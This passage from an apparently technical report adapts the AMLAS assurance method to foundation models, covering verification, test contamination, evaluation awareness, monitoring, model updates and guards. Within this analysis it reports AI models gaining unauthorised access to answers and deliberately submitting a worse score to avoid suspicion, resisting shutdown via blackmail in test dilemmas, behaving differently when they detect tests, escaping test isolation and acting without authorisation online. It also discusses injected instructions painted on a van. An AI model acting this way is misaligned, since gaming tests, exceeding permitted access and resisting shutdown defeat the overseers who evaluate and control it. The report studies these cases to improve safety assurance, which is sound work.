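with a cost of −10 for a collision. Subtracting a negative number adds to the reward, so this formula would encourage the vehicle to crash. The formal properties contain a similar slip, because the symbols for reaching the goal and for colliding have changed places. Both are probably printing errors, since the trained vehicle mostly avoids the obstacle. But a reader can find them only because the formulas are in the published record.

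AMLAS-RL is a useful precedent because it shows that the artefacts can change while the safety claims stay much the same. For a foundation model, the artefacts could include the provider's records of its training corpus and rewards. However, AMLAS-RL does not solve the problem of order, because the team still sets its requirements before it builds the model.

A closer precedent may be a safety case for a small self-driving vehicle called the QCar, which Imrie and colleagues describe as related work. Its engineers started with an existing reinforcement-learning component and applied only three stages of AMLAS, concentrating on hazards, safety requirements and validation in deployment. An integrator could follow this approach, but would still have to explain why its safety case doesn't need the missing stages.

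### Evidence that only the supplier holds

A bought component leaves gaps in assurance even if its supplier did everything well. Neumann and Singh (2026) observe in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each organisation in an AI supply chain can generally see and control only the parts it manages. Access to a model's parameters helps only partly, because the software around the model may remain closed.

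Under ISO 26262, a supplier can develop a part, such as the car motor in the earlier example, as a safety element out of context. The supplier assumes safety requirements and conditions of use, develops the part to meet them and documents the assumptions. The integrator then checks that the assumptions hold in its own vehicle. A foundation model's provider could do this for a few named uses, such as reading road signs, but it would have to choose those uses and test for them. If the provider only lists general abilities, the integrator has no assumed requirement to check.

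IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, offers three routes for software that already exists. The integrator can show that the original development complied with the standard, that the software's record in use is good enough, or that an assessment of the earlier development gives enough confidence. The compliance route fails for a model whose developer never followed the standard. Experience in use is also weak evidence, because a model that has handled millions of chats successfully may still misread stop signs in fog, and the provider may have changed the model since. Assessing the earlier development is the most promising route, but it depends on the provider's records.

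Providers publish some of this information in model cards and system cards, which are reports on a model's training, tests and limits. Their level of detail varies greatly. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* describes one set of training data as "vetted instruction tuning data", mentions "novel reinforcement learning techniques", and lists safety filtering among its data-processing steps. A reviewer could not reconstruct any design decision from these phrases. In 2025, Fortune reported that experts had criticized thin cards from Google and Meta, and that OpenAI had decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1.

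Newer reports contain more, but mostly about risks rather than training. Google's Gemini 4 Argon report gives about one page to model training and about ten to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. System cards sometimes disclose unwelcome behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic system card describing a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An integrator can learn from such cases what to test for, but not how often they occurred.

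In the European Union, some documentation is a legal duty. Article 53 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare three kinds of document:

- **For companies that build on the model,** information about its abilities and limits, its intended tasks, its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data.
- **For the authorities, on request,** fuller technical documentation, including the main design choices, the reasons for them and what the model is designed to optimise.
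- **For the public,** a summary of the content used for training.

The Act applied these duties from 2 August 2025 but gave providers of models already on the market until August 2027 to comply. It allowed the European Commission to fine providers from August 2026. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk, so a carmaker that downloads an open model may have no right to documentation written for integrators.

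The documentation for the authorities comes closest to an AMLAS development log because it covers design choices and the reasons for them, but the Act does not entitle the integrator to see it. The integrator receives the less detailed documentation, which helps it connect the model to other software but does not justify the training process. None of these documents has to link a training decision to a hazard in a particular system.

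The table compares what a provider can supply with what AMLAS requires of an integrator that uses the model for one job.

| AMLAS artefact | Nearest document from the provider | Can it replace the artefact? |
|---|---|---|
| Component description | Documentation for companies that build on the model | Largely, once the integrator adds the model's role in its own system |
| Development data | Public summary of training content | No, although the integrator has its own fine-tuning data |
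| Data generation log and validation results | General description of data sources and filtering | No, because a reviewer cannot check individual sources or the filter's errors |
| Model development log | System card, or the fuller documentation for the authorities | In part, but the integrator usually sees only the system card |
| Internal test results | The provider's own test results | No, because they do not measure the integrator's requirements, but the integrator can run its own tests |
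| Deployment assumptions log | Stated limits and conditions of use | In part, as a starting list |

The integrator could ask for more in its contract, although a carmaker has more bargaining power than a small hospital. In their *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) propose that each organisation voluntarily take on the risk assessments for which it has substantially better information or ability than the others. They also accept that a provider may leave sensitive details out of public documents, especially if auditors can see those details.

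An independent assessor could therefore read the provider's log confidentially and report to several integrators at once. The assessor could check matters relevant to every use, such as whether any training penalty had affected the model's written reasoning, but would not find decisions specific to one use, such as how to handle stop signs.

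## Verifying a model that accepts open-ended input

An integrator that cannot see a provider's training records can still test the finished model. Verification is therefore the AMLAS stage that depends least on the provider. It is meant to show that the model meets its safety requirements on inputs not used during development.

### The rules, applied to the sign detector

Hawkins and colleagues set four main rules for this stage:

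- The team carries out at least one verification activity for every ML safety requirement and records the result.
- The verification data stay hidden from the developers, and a log explains how the team ensured this.
- The evidence covers the stated dimensions of variation, such as rain and fog, and the relevant combinations of them.
- The evidence comes from testing, formal proof or both, and the team justifies its choice.

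The road-sign detector has two measurable requirements, so it needs at least two checks. The team checks that the detector's mean average precision reaches 0.90 on the verification data, then measures it again as conditions vary.

Hiding the test data matters because developers who can see the test images tend to fix the model's errors on those images without fixing the underlying weakness. How separate testing is from development depends on how critical the model is. For a medical model, the test images might come from a different hospital and the testers from a different organisation.

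Paterson and colleagues cover the dimensions of variation by adding images at the extremes of each range and images of the difficult combinations described earlier. Hawkins and colleagues also want testers to look closely at boundaries. In one of their examples, a network that predicts a car's stopping distance is safe at all but three of the tested values. The team then gathers more data around those three to find exactly where the predictions become unsafe.

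Fog shows how testing and proof can work together. A simple model of fog mixes every pixel with grey:

foggy pixel = (1 − ε) × clear pixel + ε × grey.

Testing finds the level of fog at which the detector fails its requirement. DeepCert, the tool described earlier, proves that fog below a certain level doesn't change the predicted class of any verification image. A detector has to find objects as well as classify them, so Paterson and colleagues propose a separate method to prove that small changes in the image don't make it miss one.

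This fog model is useful because engineers can relate ε to visibility on a real road, a link that many proofs lack. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a guarantee for pixel changes smaller than 0.06 is little evidence of how a network will perform in rain.

### The same rules for a vision-language model

For the vision-language model with a fixed prompt, the rule of one check per requirement still works. To check that writing in the scene does not cause the model to miss too many signs, testers can photograph the same junctions with and without written messages and compare the results, though this covers only the messages they thought of. They can also count how often the model refuses or returns an unreadable answer. The requirement to output only sign positions and labels is enforced mainly by the software filter, which they can check separately.

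Hiding the test data is harder with two groups of developers, the integrator's and the provider's. A public collection of road images may already be in the pretraining corpus. The integrator can avoid this by taking new photographs with its own cars after the provider has finished collecting training data. But if the model runs on the provider's servers, every test sends those photographs to the provider, so the integrator would need a contract forbidding the provider to keep them or train on them.

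With a fixed prompt, the conditions to cover stay the same as for the old detector. Formal proof does not carry over so easily.

### How far formal proof reaches

A proof can establish that a network behaves correctly on every input in a defined region, including inputs that nobody has tested. The most common property is local robustness. For a network *h*, an image *x* and a limit ε, it states that

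h(x′) = h(x) for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε.

Such proofs take a lot of computation. In a common network design, each unit passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. A verification tool may have to check both cases for every unit, and 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Tools can rule out most combinations in groups, but the computation needed still rises steeply with the size of the network.

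The clearest successes involve small networks whose inputs have a physical meaning. Hawkins and colleagues cite ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that gives steering advice to unmanned aircraft. One version uses neural networks that each have 300 hidden units and five inputs, such as distance and speed. Researchers proved that its alerting regions contained no inconsistent alerts. For an unmanned aircraft system, a tool called DeepSafe found regions of the input space where the advice was always a weak left turn. Engineers can use both results directly because they are stated in physical quantities rather than pixel values.

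Research tools have since handled image classifiers with millions of parameters, but usually only for small changes to one image at a time. In 2025, Paterson and colleagues wrote that the methods did not yet scale to the networks in many industrial applications. Vision-language models commonly have billions of parameters. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists formal methods as a type of evidence, but notes that developers of opaque modern systems must establish behaviour by experiment because they cannot derive it by analysis.

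*Semantic Verification of Foundation Models*, Jha's slides from the research institute SRI International, describes a way to state properties in terms of concepts instead of pixels. For example, when a classifier predicts "truck", its internal representation should match "wheels" more closely than "beak". Despite the title, Jha examines ResNet18, a small image classifier, and uses a vision-language model to connect the classifier's representations to words. The results are statistical, such as the share of truck images for which a property holds, so the method is useful for finding weaknesses but doesn't prove anything about a foundation model.

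More computing power would solve only part of the problem, because nobody has a formula for a requirement such as "ignores instructions painted on a van". A tool can search the region of small pixel changes around an image, but sentences have no comparable measure of distance, since adding "not" is a tiny edit that can reverse the meaning.

The carmaker can still prove something useful about the ordinary software around the model. For example, it could prove that the output filter passes only valid lists of signs, whatever the model produces, and this proof would not depend on the model's size. It would still have to test whether the lists are correct.

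### How many trials a failure rate needs

The earlier figure of 59 images without a miss is one case of a general rule. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it completes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

A team needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. If one trial fails, the team needs about 47,000 trials in total, and if two fail, about 63,000.

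The trials have to be independent, but video frames are not, because a model that misses a sign in one frame will often miss it in the next. The team should therefore count approaches to signs instead of frames. At 10 frames a second, 30,000 frames make 50 minutes of video, and if each stop sign appears in 50 frames, they show only 600 signs. With 600 approaches and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/600, or 0.5%, which is 50 times the claimed rate.

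The trials also have to be a random sample of real use. AMLAS verification data are not, because they are chosen to over-represent hard cases. They are good for finding weaknesses, but they do not measure the failure rate on the road. To estimate that rate, the carmaker needs a second test set, which it could draw at random from approaches its cars have recorded.

If the carmaker knows how common each condition is, it can also sample conditions separately and weight the results. Suppose 2% of approaches are in fog, and the model passes 1,000 randomly chosen foggy approaches. Its failure rate in fog is then below 0.3%, so fog contributes at most 0.02 × 0.3% = 0.006% to the overall rate. That is more than half of the 1 in 10,000 failure rate the carmaker wants to claim.

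In bounded use, this kind of claim can hold. The operating domain defines the roads, the cameras and the prompt, so "all approaches to stop signs by these cars" is a real population from which the carmaker can sample. The calculation doesn't require the team to fill every combination of conditions, either. It does have two limits:

- A condition that occurs once in 100,000 approaches will probably not appear in the sample at all, so a low overall rate can hide a dangerous rare case.
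- Nobody draws an attack at random. Someone who paints a message on a van chooses the words most likely to work, so a low failure rate on ordinary roads is no evidence about hostile writing.

A model in general release has no defined population of requests to sample from. People ask a more capable model for different things, and other companies build new products on it, so a sample of 30,000 requests from last month's conversations with the provider's previous model would describe only last month's users. The provider could still report the new model's failure rate on those requests, as long as it did not present that figure as the failure rate in future use.

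A single failure rate would also be less informative for a foundation model than for a car. A service that answered 100 million requests a day and failed on 1 in 10,000 would fail 10,000 times a day. Some of those failures would be trivial and others could be fatal, but the rate doesn't measure their severity.

### Test items and near copies in training data

The calculation assumes that none of the tests were in the model's training data. If half of the test images were, and the model gets all of those right, the measured failure rate will be half the true one.

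A model that searches the web during a test can come across the answers, even if the test was kept out of its training data. According to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026), answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, have leaked onto the web through academic papers, blog posts and code repositories. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers.

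Test designers can reduce this risk by writing new questions and publishing only some of them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that are easy for people, with 112 released and 432 kept private. The sign-detector team could likewise keep its photographs private.

Training on examples that merely resemble the test causes a subtler problem. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional test dilemmas, such as one where a model working as an agent could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also explained the ethical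 reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%.

Despite these promising figures, training directly on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call the approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Similarly, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after this kind of training, but in situations far from the training examples it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way.

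Training worked better with quite different material, conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Three million tokens of these conversations improved the test result as much as about 85 million tokens of dilemmas similar to those in the test, and the model trained on them also did best in an audit. Because the conversations did not resemble the test, the test result was better evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

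These experiments used older models from one company, but they support the AMLAS rule about hidden data and show that the rule needs an addition for foundation models. A developer can follow the rule by never looking at the test items and still undermine the test by training on close imitations of them. A provider should therefore report how closely its training data resemble each safety test.

This matters less for the sign detector. The carmaker wants its model to recognise stop signs in fog, so it should train on foggy stop signs and test on other foggy stop signs. Kutasov and colleagues also consider direct training sensible for some narrow problems, such as a specific way of getting around a model's safeguards. Direct training becomes a problem when a test is used to judge a much wider range of behaviour than it covers, as most safety tests of general-purpose models are.

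### Answers with no agreed reference

A tester also needs to know the right answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of very hard questions. In 16 of them, the official answer was wrong or physically impossible.

Easy test questions can also be flawed. While building their exam, Kelly and colleagues wrote groups of closely related questions and kept 251 groups that people could solve. They then discarded 115 of these, nearly half, because of ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task. Human answers are also an imperfect reference, since individual people answered the remaining questions correctly 90.8% of the time.

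Even a small share of wrong reference labels can outnumber the failures that a demanding safety claim allows. If 0.1% of labels are wrong, a perfect sign detector will appear to fail about 30 times in 30,000 trials. The team can check those 30 cases by hand and correct the labels. Cases where the label and the model make the same mistake, such as missing a sign behind a branch, are much harder to find. If label errors hide half of the model's real failures, the team needs twice as many trials to support the same claim.

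A stop sign is either there or not, but there may be no single correct answer when a person asks a chat assistant whether to see a doctor, and reasonable experts may disagree. Lee and colleagues observe that developers then argue by comparison, claiming that the AI is no worse than the people or software already doing the job. AMLAS also allows this, since a team may base its target on the performance of a careful human driver. But Lee and colleagues note that many of the existing systems were never formally certified, so being no worse than them does not show that the AI is acceptably safe. The provider of a generally released model would also have to choose a different comparison for each use.

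### Different answers to the same question

A conventional detector normally gives the same output each time it processes the same image. A language model usually picks each token at random from the likely ones, so it can answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time.

Kelly and colleagues measured this with 18 models. Their 544 questions form 136 groups of four, each with one original and three variants that need the same skill. Each model answered every question six times. They report the usual single-try accuracy and also a much stricter score, the probability that a model is right in all 16 of 16 answers, four to each question in a group. If *c* of the six answers to a question are right, that question's contribution is

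C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. A model that gets five out of six right scores 5/15, or one third, on that question, and the scores of the four questions are multiplied together.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% on the strict score. Differences between models were also larger on the strict score. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and 29.4 points on the strict score.

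If every answer failed independently, GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try accuracy of 97.8% would give a strict score of about 70% (0.978¹⁶). It scored 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions that it sometimes got wrong. A tester can tell these apart only by trying each question more than once. Repeated tries don't replace new images, though, because 10 tries on each of 3,000 images are not 30,000 independent trials.

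An integrator can remove much of the randomness by making the model always choose its most probable token. Results can still vary between similar questions, which is a more serious problem for the coverage rule because it relies on similar cases giving similar results. Kelly and colleagues found that failing one question only weakly predicted failing others in its group. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three questions caused very few errors. Testers therefore need more variants in each group than they would for a system that responds consistently to similar inputs.

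Several detailed findings are directly relevant to road signs. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and the largest single cause was misjudging a position, direction or path in an image. Partly hidden or overlapping objects contributed to 16% of the cases that a judge model reviewed. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon used less reasoning, its strict score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but only 3.1 points on vision. This suits a carmaker that needs an answer in a tenth of a second, but it also means that more reasoning time would not fix most errors of perception.

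Claude Opus 5.5 also refused in 1.6% of tries, although the tasks were harmless. The requirement suggested earlier, a readable list of signs in at least 99.9% of frames, allows only 0.1% for refusals and all other unusable answers. To support it, a carmaker would need to test about 3,000 independent frames without getting an unusable answer.

These percentages don't predict how often a model would fail on the road. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so their exam, like AMLAS verification data, over-represents hard cases. The exam is good evidence that single-try accuracy overstates reliability, but an integrator has to measure how much it does so on its own task.

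### Models that recognise a test

Testing also assumes that a model behaves the same way in the test as in use. Engineers have little reason to doubt this for narrow detectors, but many language models can distinguish a test from actual use.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three large closed-source developers scored highest in its family. Asking directly probably shows the most that a model can recognise, and it might notice less if nobody asked.

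A model's answers do not reliably show whether it has noticed that it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used the internal activity of six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters to separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 for every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it thought it was being tested.

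Recognising a test would do no harm if it did not affect behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed:

- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. A correct description and an incorrect one shifted the results in opposite directions.
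- In a tentative experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to one task stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of attempts instead of 34%. The previous version barely changed, from 57% to 53%.
- Anthropic's internal audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of being tested seemed to shape a choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% to 36% for earlier models. As cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out, the company gives little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse.

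A safety case cannot correct for this with a fixed margin, because a test may make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. The problem also affects evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, since a model that recognises a test for that capability could deliberately do badly on it.

The carmaker can largely avoid the problem by replaying frames its cars recorded on the road, with the same prompt the cars use. The model might still recognise synthetic fog as artificial. To check, the team could ask the model to sort test frames from road frames, as Li and colleagues did with conversations. If it does no better than chance, it probably isn't recognising the test, provided it answers honestly.

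A provider can try something similar by taking real conversations and having its new model rewrite the latest replies. Li and colleagues found that even after they had replaced up to nine messages, the model family that wrote the original conversation still affected how much the conversation seemed like a test. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

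## Deployment, monitoring and model updates

Verification results describe a model as the team tested it, on particular hardware and with particular inputs. In the last AMLAS stage, the team has to show that the system still meets its safety requirements after engineers install the model. Paterson and colleagues apply this stage to every update as well as to the first installation, which is demanding for an integrator whose supplier keeps changing the model.

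### Assumptions, tests and monitors

The team's deployment assumptions log covers the hardware, sensors and software libraries, as well as the inputs the model is likely to receive. If the real platform differs from the log, the team must show that the difference is harmless, for example with evidence that a newer version of a library is compatible with the old one. The integration test plan states the expected results and justifies the choice of tests.

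One claim in the stage's argument pattern is that the team will acceptably manage any violation of the assumptions during operation. Monitoring is the main support for this claim. If online monitoring shows that the component no longer meets its requirements, the wider system needs a way to recover, such as switching to another component or a more cautious mode. Paterson and colleagues still list the design of suitable monitors as an open question.

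One difficulty in monitoring is that the correct output is seldom available for comparison. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, points out that if conventional software could find the correct output for every input, engineers would install that software instead of the AI. Monitors therefore check the model's surroundings, internal state or outputs for signs of trouble. These signs can be hard to interpret. For example, a detector may be approved only for certain lighting, but deciding whether an image meets that condition is much harder than checking a temperature against a limit. Adelard advises against relying heavily on software that detects unfamiliar inputs, and against treating a model's confidence score as a probability.

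A car can sometimes use a later detection to check earlier frames. If the detector first finds a stop sign at 30 metres, the car can search its stored frames and count those between 80 and 30 metres in which the detector missed the sign. This gives a running check on the requirement to find signs in 95% of frames. But signs the detector never finds aren't counted, so the check omits the worst failures.

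### A prostate cancer system in three hospital trusts

Monitoring is easier in a hospital where a pathologist examines every case anyway. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) studies the Paige Prostate Suite, which three National Health Service trusts in England were trying out. One of its models marks a biopsy slide as benign or suspicious, highlights the most suspicious spot and maps the suspicious tissue. Another model grades the cancer. The pathologist can look at these results but makes the diagnosis.

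The team mapped the route from biopsy to diagnosis and asked what would happen if an output were missing, unrequested, early, late or incorrect. They identified eight hazards. One is the under-annotated tissue map mentioned earlier, in which the system correctly reports cancer but marks only part of the tumour. The software calculates the tumour's length from the map, so the length would be wrong too.

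Under AMLAS, such a finding sends the team back to the first stage, where it has to ask what harm an incomplete map could do, which controls already exist, and whether the component needs a new safety requirement. Jia and colleagues judged this hazard unlikely and required no further controls. They rated its severity as minor because the extent of a tumour affects the patient's treatment less than the diagnosis or the cancer's grade does.

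The example is weaker than Paterson and colleagues suggest. They describe the hazard as one that nobody had identified during design, but according to Jia and colleagues, the developers had already listed a general hazard of false quantification or grading, and the deployment study divided it into four more precise ones. Three of those concern the tissue map, a feature that the version approved in the United States did not have. The study therefore shows that deployment can refine a hazard list, but it is less clear that it found a wholly new hazard.

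Other findings depended on the hospital. One trust did not give the system access to patients' identities, so its engineers removed them from the slides and matched the results to patients afterwards. This created a new risk of attaching a result to the wrong person, which the engineers controlled by giving each patient's results a unique link.

The tissue map also reduced an older risk. In an earlier study without the map, the system correctly reported cancer but highlighted a benign spot, and a pathologist changed a correct diagnosis of cancer to benign. The map now shows the other suspicious areas. Jia and colleagues would raise this hazard's severity rating again if pathologists searched the rest of the slide less carefully, and only continued monitoring could reveal that change. Their ratings are expert judgements, and the authors include two Paige employees and two members of the AMLAS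 team.

The trial is also a good model for monitoring. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* covers 1,613 cases, 1,049 of them diagnosed with AI assistance. The hospitals began with no AI. In the next two phases, pathologists completed their own report before seeing the system's results, and any disagreement was recorded and settled before they issued the diagnosis. An integrator could introduce a language model in the same way, at least where a person already does the job.

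The three trusts used the same algorithm but connected it to their computers in three different ways. Moving a trained component to a new setting therefore requires new assurance, even if nobody retrains it. Paterson and colleagues cite a 2023 workshop paper by Picardi and others, *Transfer assurance for machine learning in autonomous systems*, as part of continuing work on this through-life assurance. The assumptions log is a practical starting point, because a team can compare it with the new site line by line. Every bounded use of a foundation model moves it to a new setting, but the provider has no log from an original setting to compare.

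### What the log must contain for a foundation model

For the road-sign detector, the log mostly covers the camera, the computer and the expected images. A foundation model's log needs more entries because, as Lee and colleagues observe, prompts, retrieved documents, tools and the way people work with the model all strongly affect its behaviour. The voyage planner for autonomous vessels would probably involve all of these, so it is a better example than the sign detector.

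| Item | What the log records for a voyage planner | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **System prompt** (standing instructions sent with every request) | The exact text, and who may change it | Compare the text in use with the approved copy at each start |
| **Retrieved documents** (texts that software finds and adds to the prompt) | Permitted sources, who can add to them, and the maximum age of a forecast | Reject anything from another source or past its date |
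| **Tools and permissions** | The model can read charts and weather data, but cannot steer or send messages | Attempt each forbidden action from the installed system |
| **Sampling settings** | How randomly the model picks tokens, and the limits on its reasoning and answers | Record the settings with every request |
| **Model version** | The exact version, and any filters the provider runs around it | Stop the planner if the version changes |

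Test results apply only to the combination of model version, prompt, tools and sampling settings that the team tested. Two prompts, three sets of tools and two sampling settings make 12 combinations for one model version. Adelard recommends configuration control (recording and approving every change) for anything that may affect the final system's behaviour. Engineers should therefore follow the same procedure for rewording a prompt as for replacing a library.

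Retrieved documents are the hardest to control because their content changes daily. The team can approve a rule for selecting documents but not the documents themselves, so it has to assume that nobody hostile can write to the permitted sources.

When a provider releases a model for general use, other people choose the prompts, documents and tools. The provider can log its own default settings and publish conditions of use, but it has no finished system to check them against.

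### A false assumption about the environment

Incidents that Anthropic disclosed show how much can depend on one entry in such a log. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case on 9 September. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. As is normal in such tests, the models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions, so isolation was a critical protection.

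These were tests, not deployments, but the missing check is the same. A team that assumes the platform has no internet access can test this by trying to connect from inside the environment before starting the model. The check matters even more when another organisation runs the environment, as in the incidents reported in July.

The team should also keep separate records of what it tells the model and what it has confirmed. In these tests, the statement about internet access was false. Telling a model that a barrier exists may make it less cautious if the barrier is missing.

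A correct entry can also become false during operation. Anthropic's July post mentions OpenAI's disclosure that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. A team that deploys a capable agent therefore has to check the agent's isolation at the start and monitor it continuously afterwards. A confirmed entry also does not make the agent's behaviour safe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

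### When the provider changes the model

Once Paige releases a version of its prostate cancer system, the algorithm stays fixed, and hospitals cannot adjust it. Many integrators of language models don't have that stability. Lee and colleagues point out that a provider may change a model without notice, whereas aircraft software stays frozen after certification.

For ordinary software, engineers work out which parts a change affects and retest them. Adelard explains that this fails for machine learning because retraining can change behaviour that seems unrelated to what the developers meant to change. Even reordering the training data can produce a noticeably different model. Engineers should expect each update to remove some errors and introduce others. Adelard concludes that almost any change to the training process will probably require complete revalidation.

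Integrators have three main ways to manage this:

- **Version pinning.** The provider agrees to keep supplying a named version. This gives the integrator time, but the provider may eventually withdraw the version or change the filters around it. An integrator that downloads the model's parameters has a more reliable pin, although it then has to arrange its own corrections when someone finds a serious fault.
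- **Regression tests.** The integrator runs a stored set of tests on the new version and compares the results with those of the old one.
- **Re-approval.** The integrator reviews the hazards and the safety case again before the new version may control anything. Until then, the new version can run alongside the old one without anyone acting on its answers.

Regression tests need to be as large as the original verification to support the same claim about rare failures. If an update introduces a failure that occurs once in 10,000 approaches to a stop sign, 3,000 randomly chosen approaches have about a 26% chance of revealing it, compared with 95% for 30,000. A smaller set of tests can still catch obvious faults quickly.

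The overall score can also stay the same when the errors change. If the old and new versions each miss 90 of 3,000 signs, the miss rate is 3% for both. But if they miss entirely different signs, the new version misses 90 that the old one detected. The team should compare the results case by case and check whether the rest of the car can handle the new errors.

The same test data also become weaker evidence each time the team uses them. If engineers keep adjusting the prompt until a new model version passes, the tests become development data and the team needs new ones. Adelard suggests that maintaining a justification may be feasible only for systems that need very few updates. An integrator should therefore estimate the cost of re-approval before choosing a supplier, and ask for enough notice of model changes to complete the re-approval.

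### Assuring the guards around the model

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) would avoid much of this work by trusting the model as little as possible and assuring simpler components, called guards, that check or override it. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, they argue that engineers need a near-complete understanding of any critical component, which they consider infeasible for AI built on machine learning. Most of the evidence that AMLAS collects instead supports assurance in the model itself, an approach Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective.

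Their argument against relying on tests is partly numerical. A critical aircraft system may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. If engineers know only that a system has run for *n* hours without failure, they can give it only about an even chance of running for another *n* without failure. If they already have strong grounds to believe that it contains no faults, the same test can support a prediction of failure-free operation for about 10*n* hours. Engineers can have such grounds for a small, conventional guard, but not for a large neural network.

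The voyage planner shows how much a guard can achieve. For grounding on charted hazards,

chance of an unsafe voyage = chance of an unsafe plan × chance that the chart check passes an unsafe plan.

If the check passes no more than 1 in 100,000 unsafe plans of any kind, the probability that a plan is unsafe and passes the check cannot exceed 1 in 100,000, however bad the model is. A model update could make the planner less useful, but it could not break this limit. The argument does not depend on evidence about pretraining, fine-tuning or the provider's tests.

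The guard needs an accurate chart, and it protects only against the hazards it checks for. A route that avoids every rock can still leave the vessel without fuel. The guard also doesn't show that the model is worth using. Adelard notes that if every permitted output is safe, a random number generator would be safe in the same role.

### The need to specify acceptable output

A guard can reject a bad output only if someone has specified what counts as acceptable. This is fairly easy for a ship's route or for an unmanned aircraft that must stay within a set area, because conventional navigation can check both. It is harder for a self-driving car, whose guard must also locate pedestrians. If the guard uses the same perception system as the driving software, it will miss the same pedestrians.

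Bloomfield and Rushby use the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 to illustrate the problem. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept reclassifying her, including as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", and never established where she was going. A guard that checked the car's planned path against the software's account of the scene would have had no reliable trajectory for her.

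Their first reply is that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Software can simulate a proposed design or test a plan even if it can't create either. Frequent failures by the model are then tolerable, as long as the check is reliable and there is time for another attempt.

Another reply is to add diversity, in the form of a second system with a different design or different training data. If each system fails once in 10,000 cases and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million. But Bloomfield and Rushby call this multiplication naive, because some scenes are difficult for every system. If the second system fails in one of every ten cases where the first does, both fail together once in 100,000 cases, a thousand times more often than if the failures were independent. They therefore use diversity mainly to reduce how often the system needs a conventional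 emergency backup, such as automatic braking.

They also propose dividing the operating domain into smaller ones, each with its own guard. Radar and emergency braking may suit slow traffic, while a motorway needs a guard that senses further ahead and adjusts speed. The car then needs a new component that reliably recognises which domain it is in. This component must also be assured, although its task should be simpler than driving.

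For the sign detector, a conventional guard could slow the car wherever a map shows a stop sign, whatever the model outputs. It would protect against the painted van at mapped junctions but not at temporary roadworks. The model may also be least reliable on the unmapped signs there, so the carmaker would have to test it on them separately.

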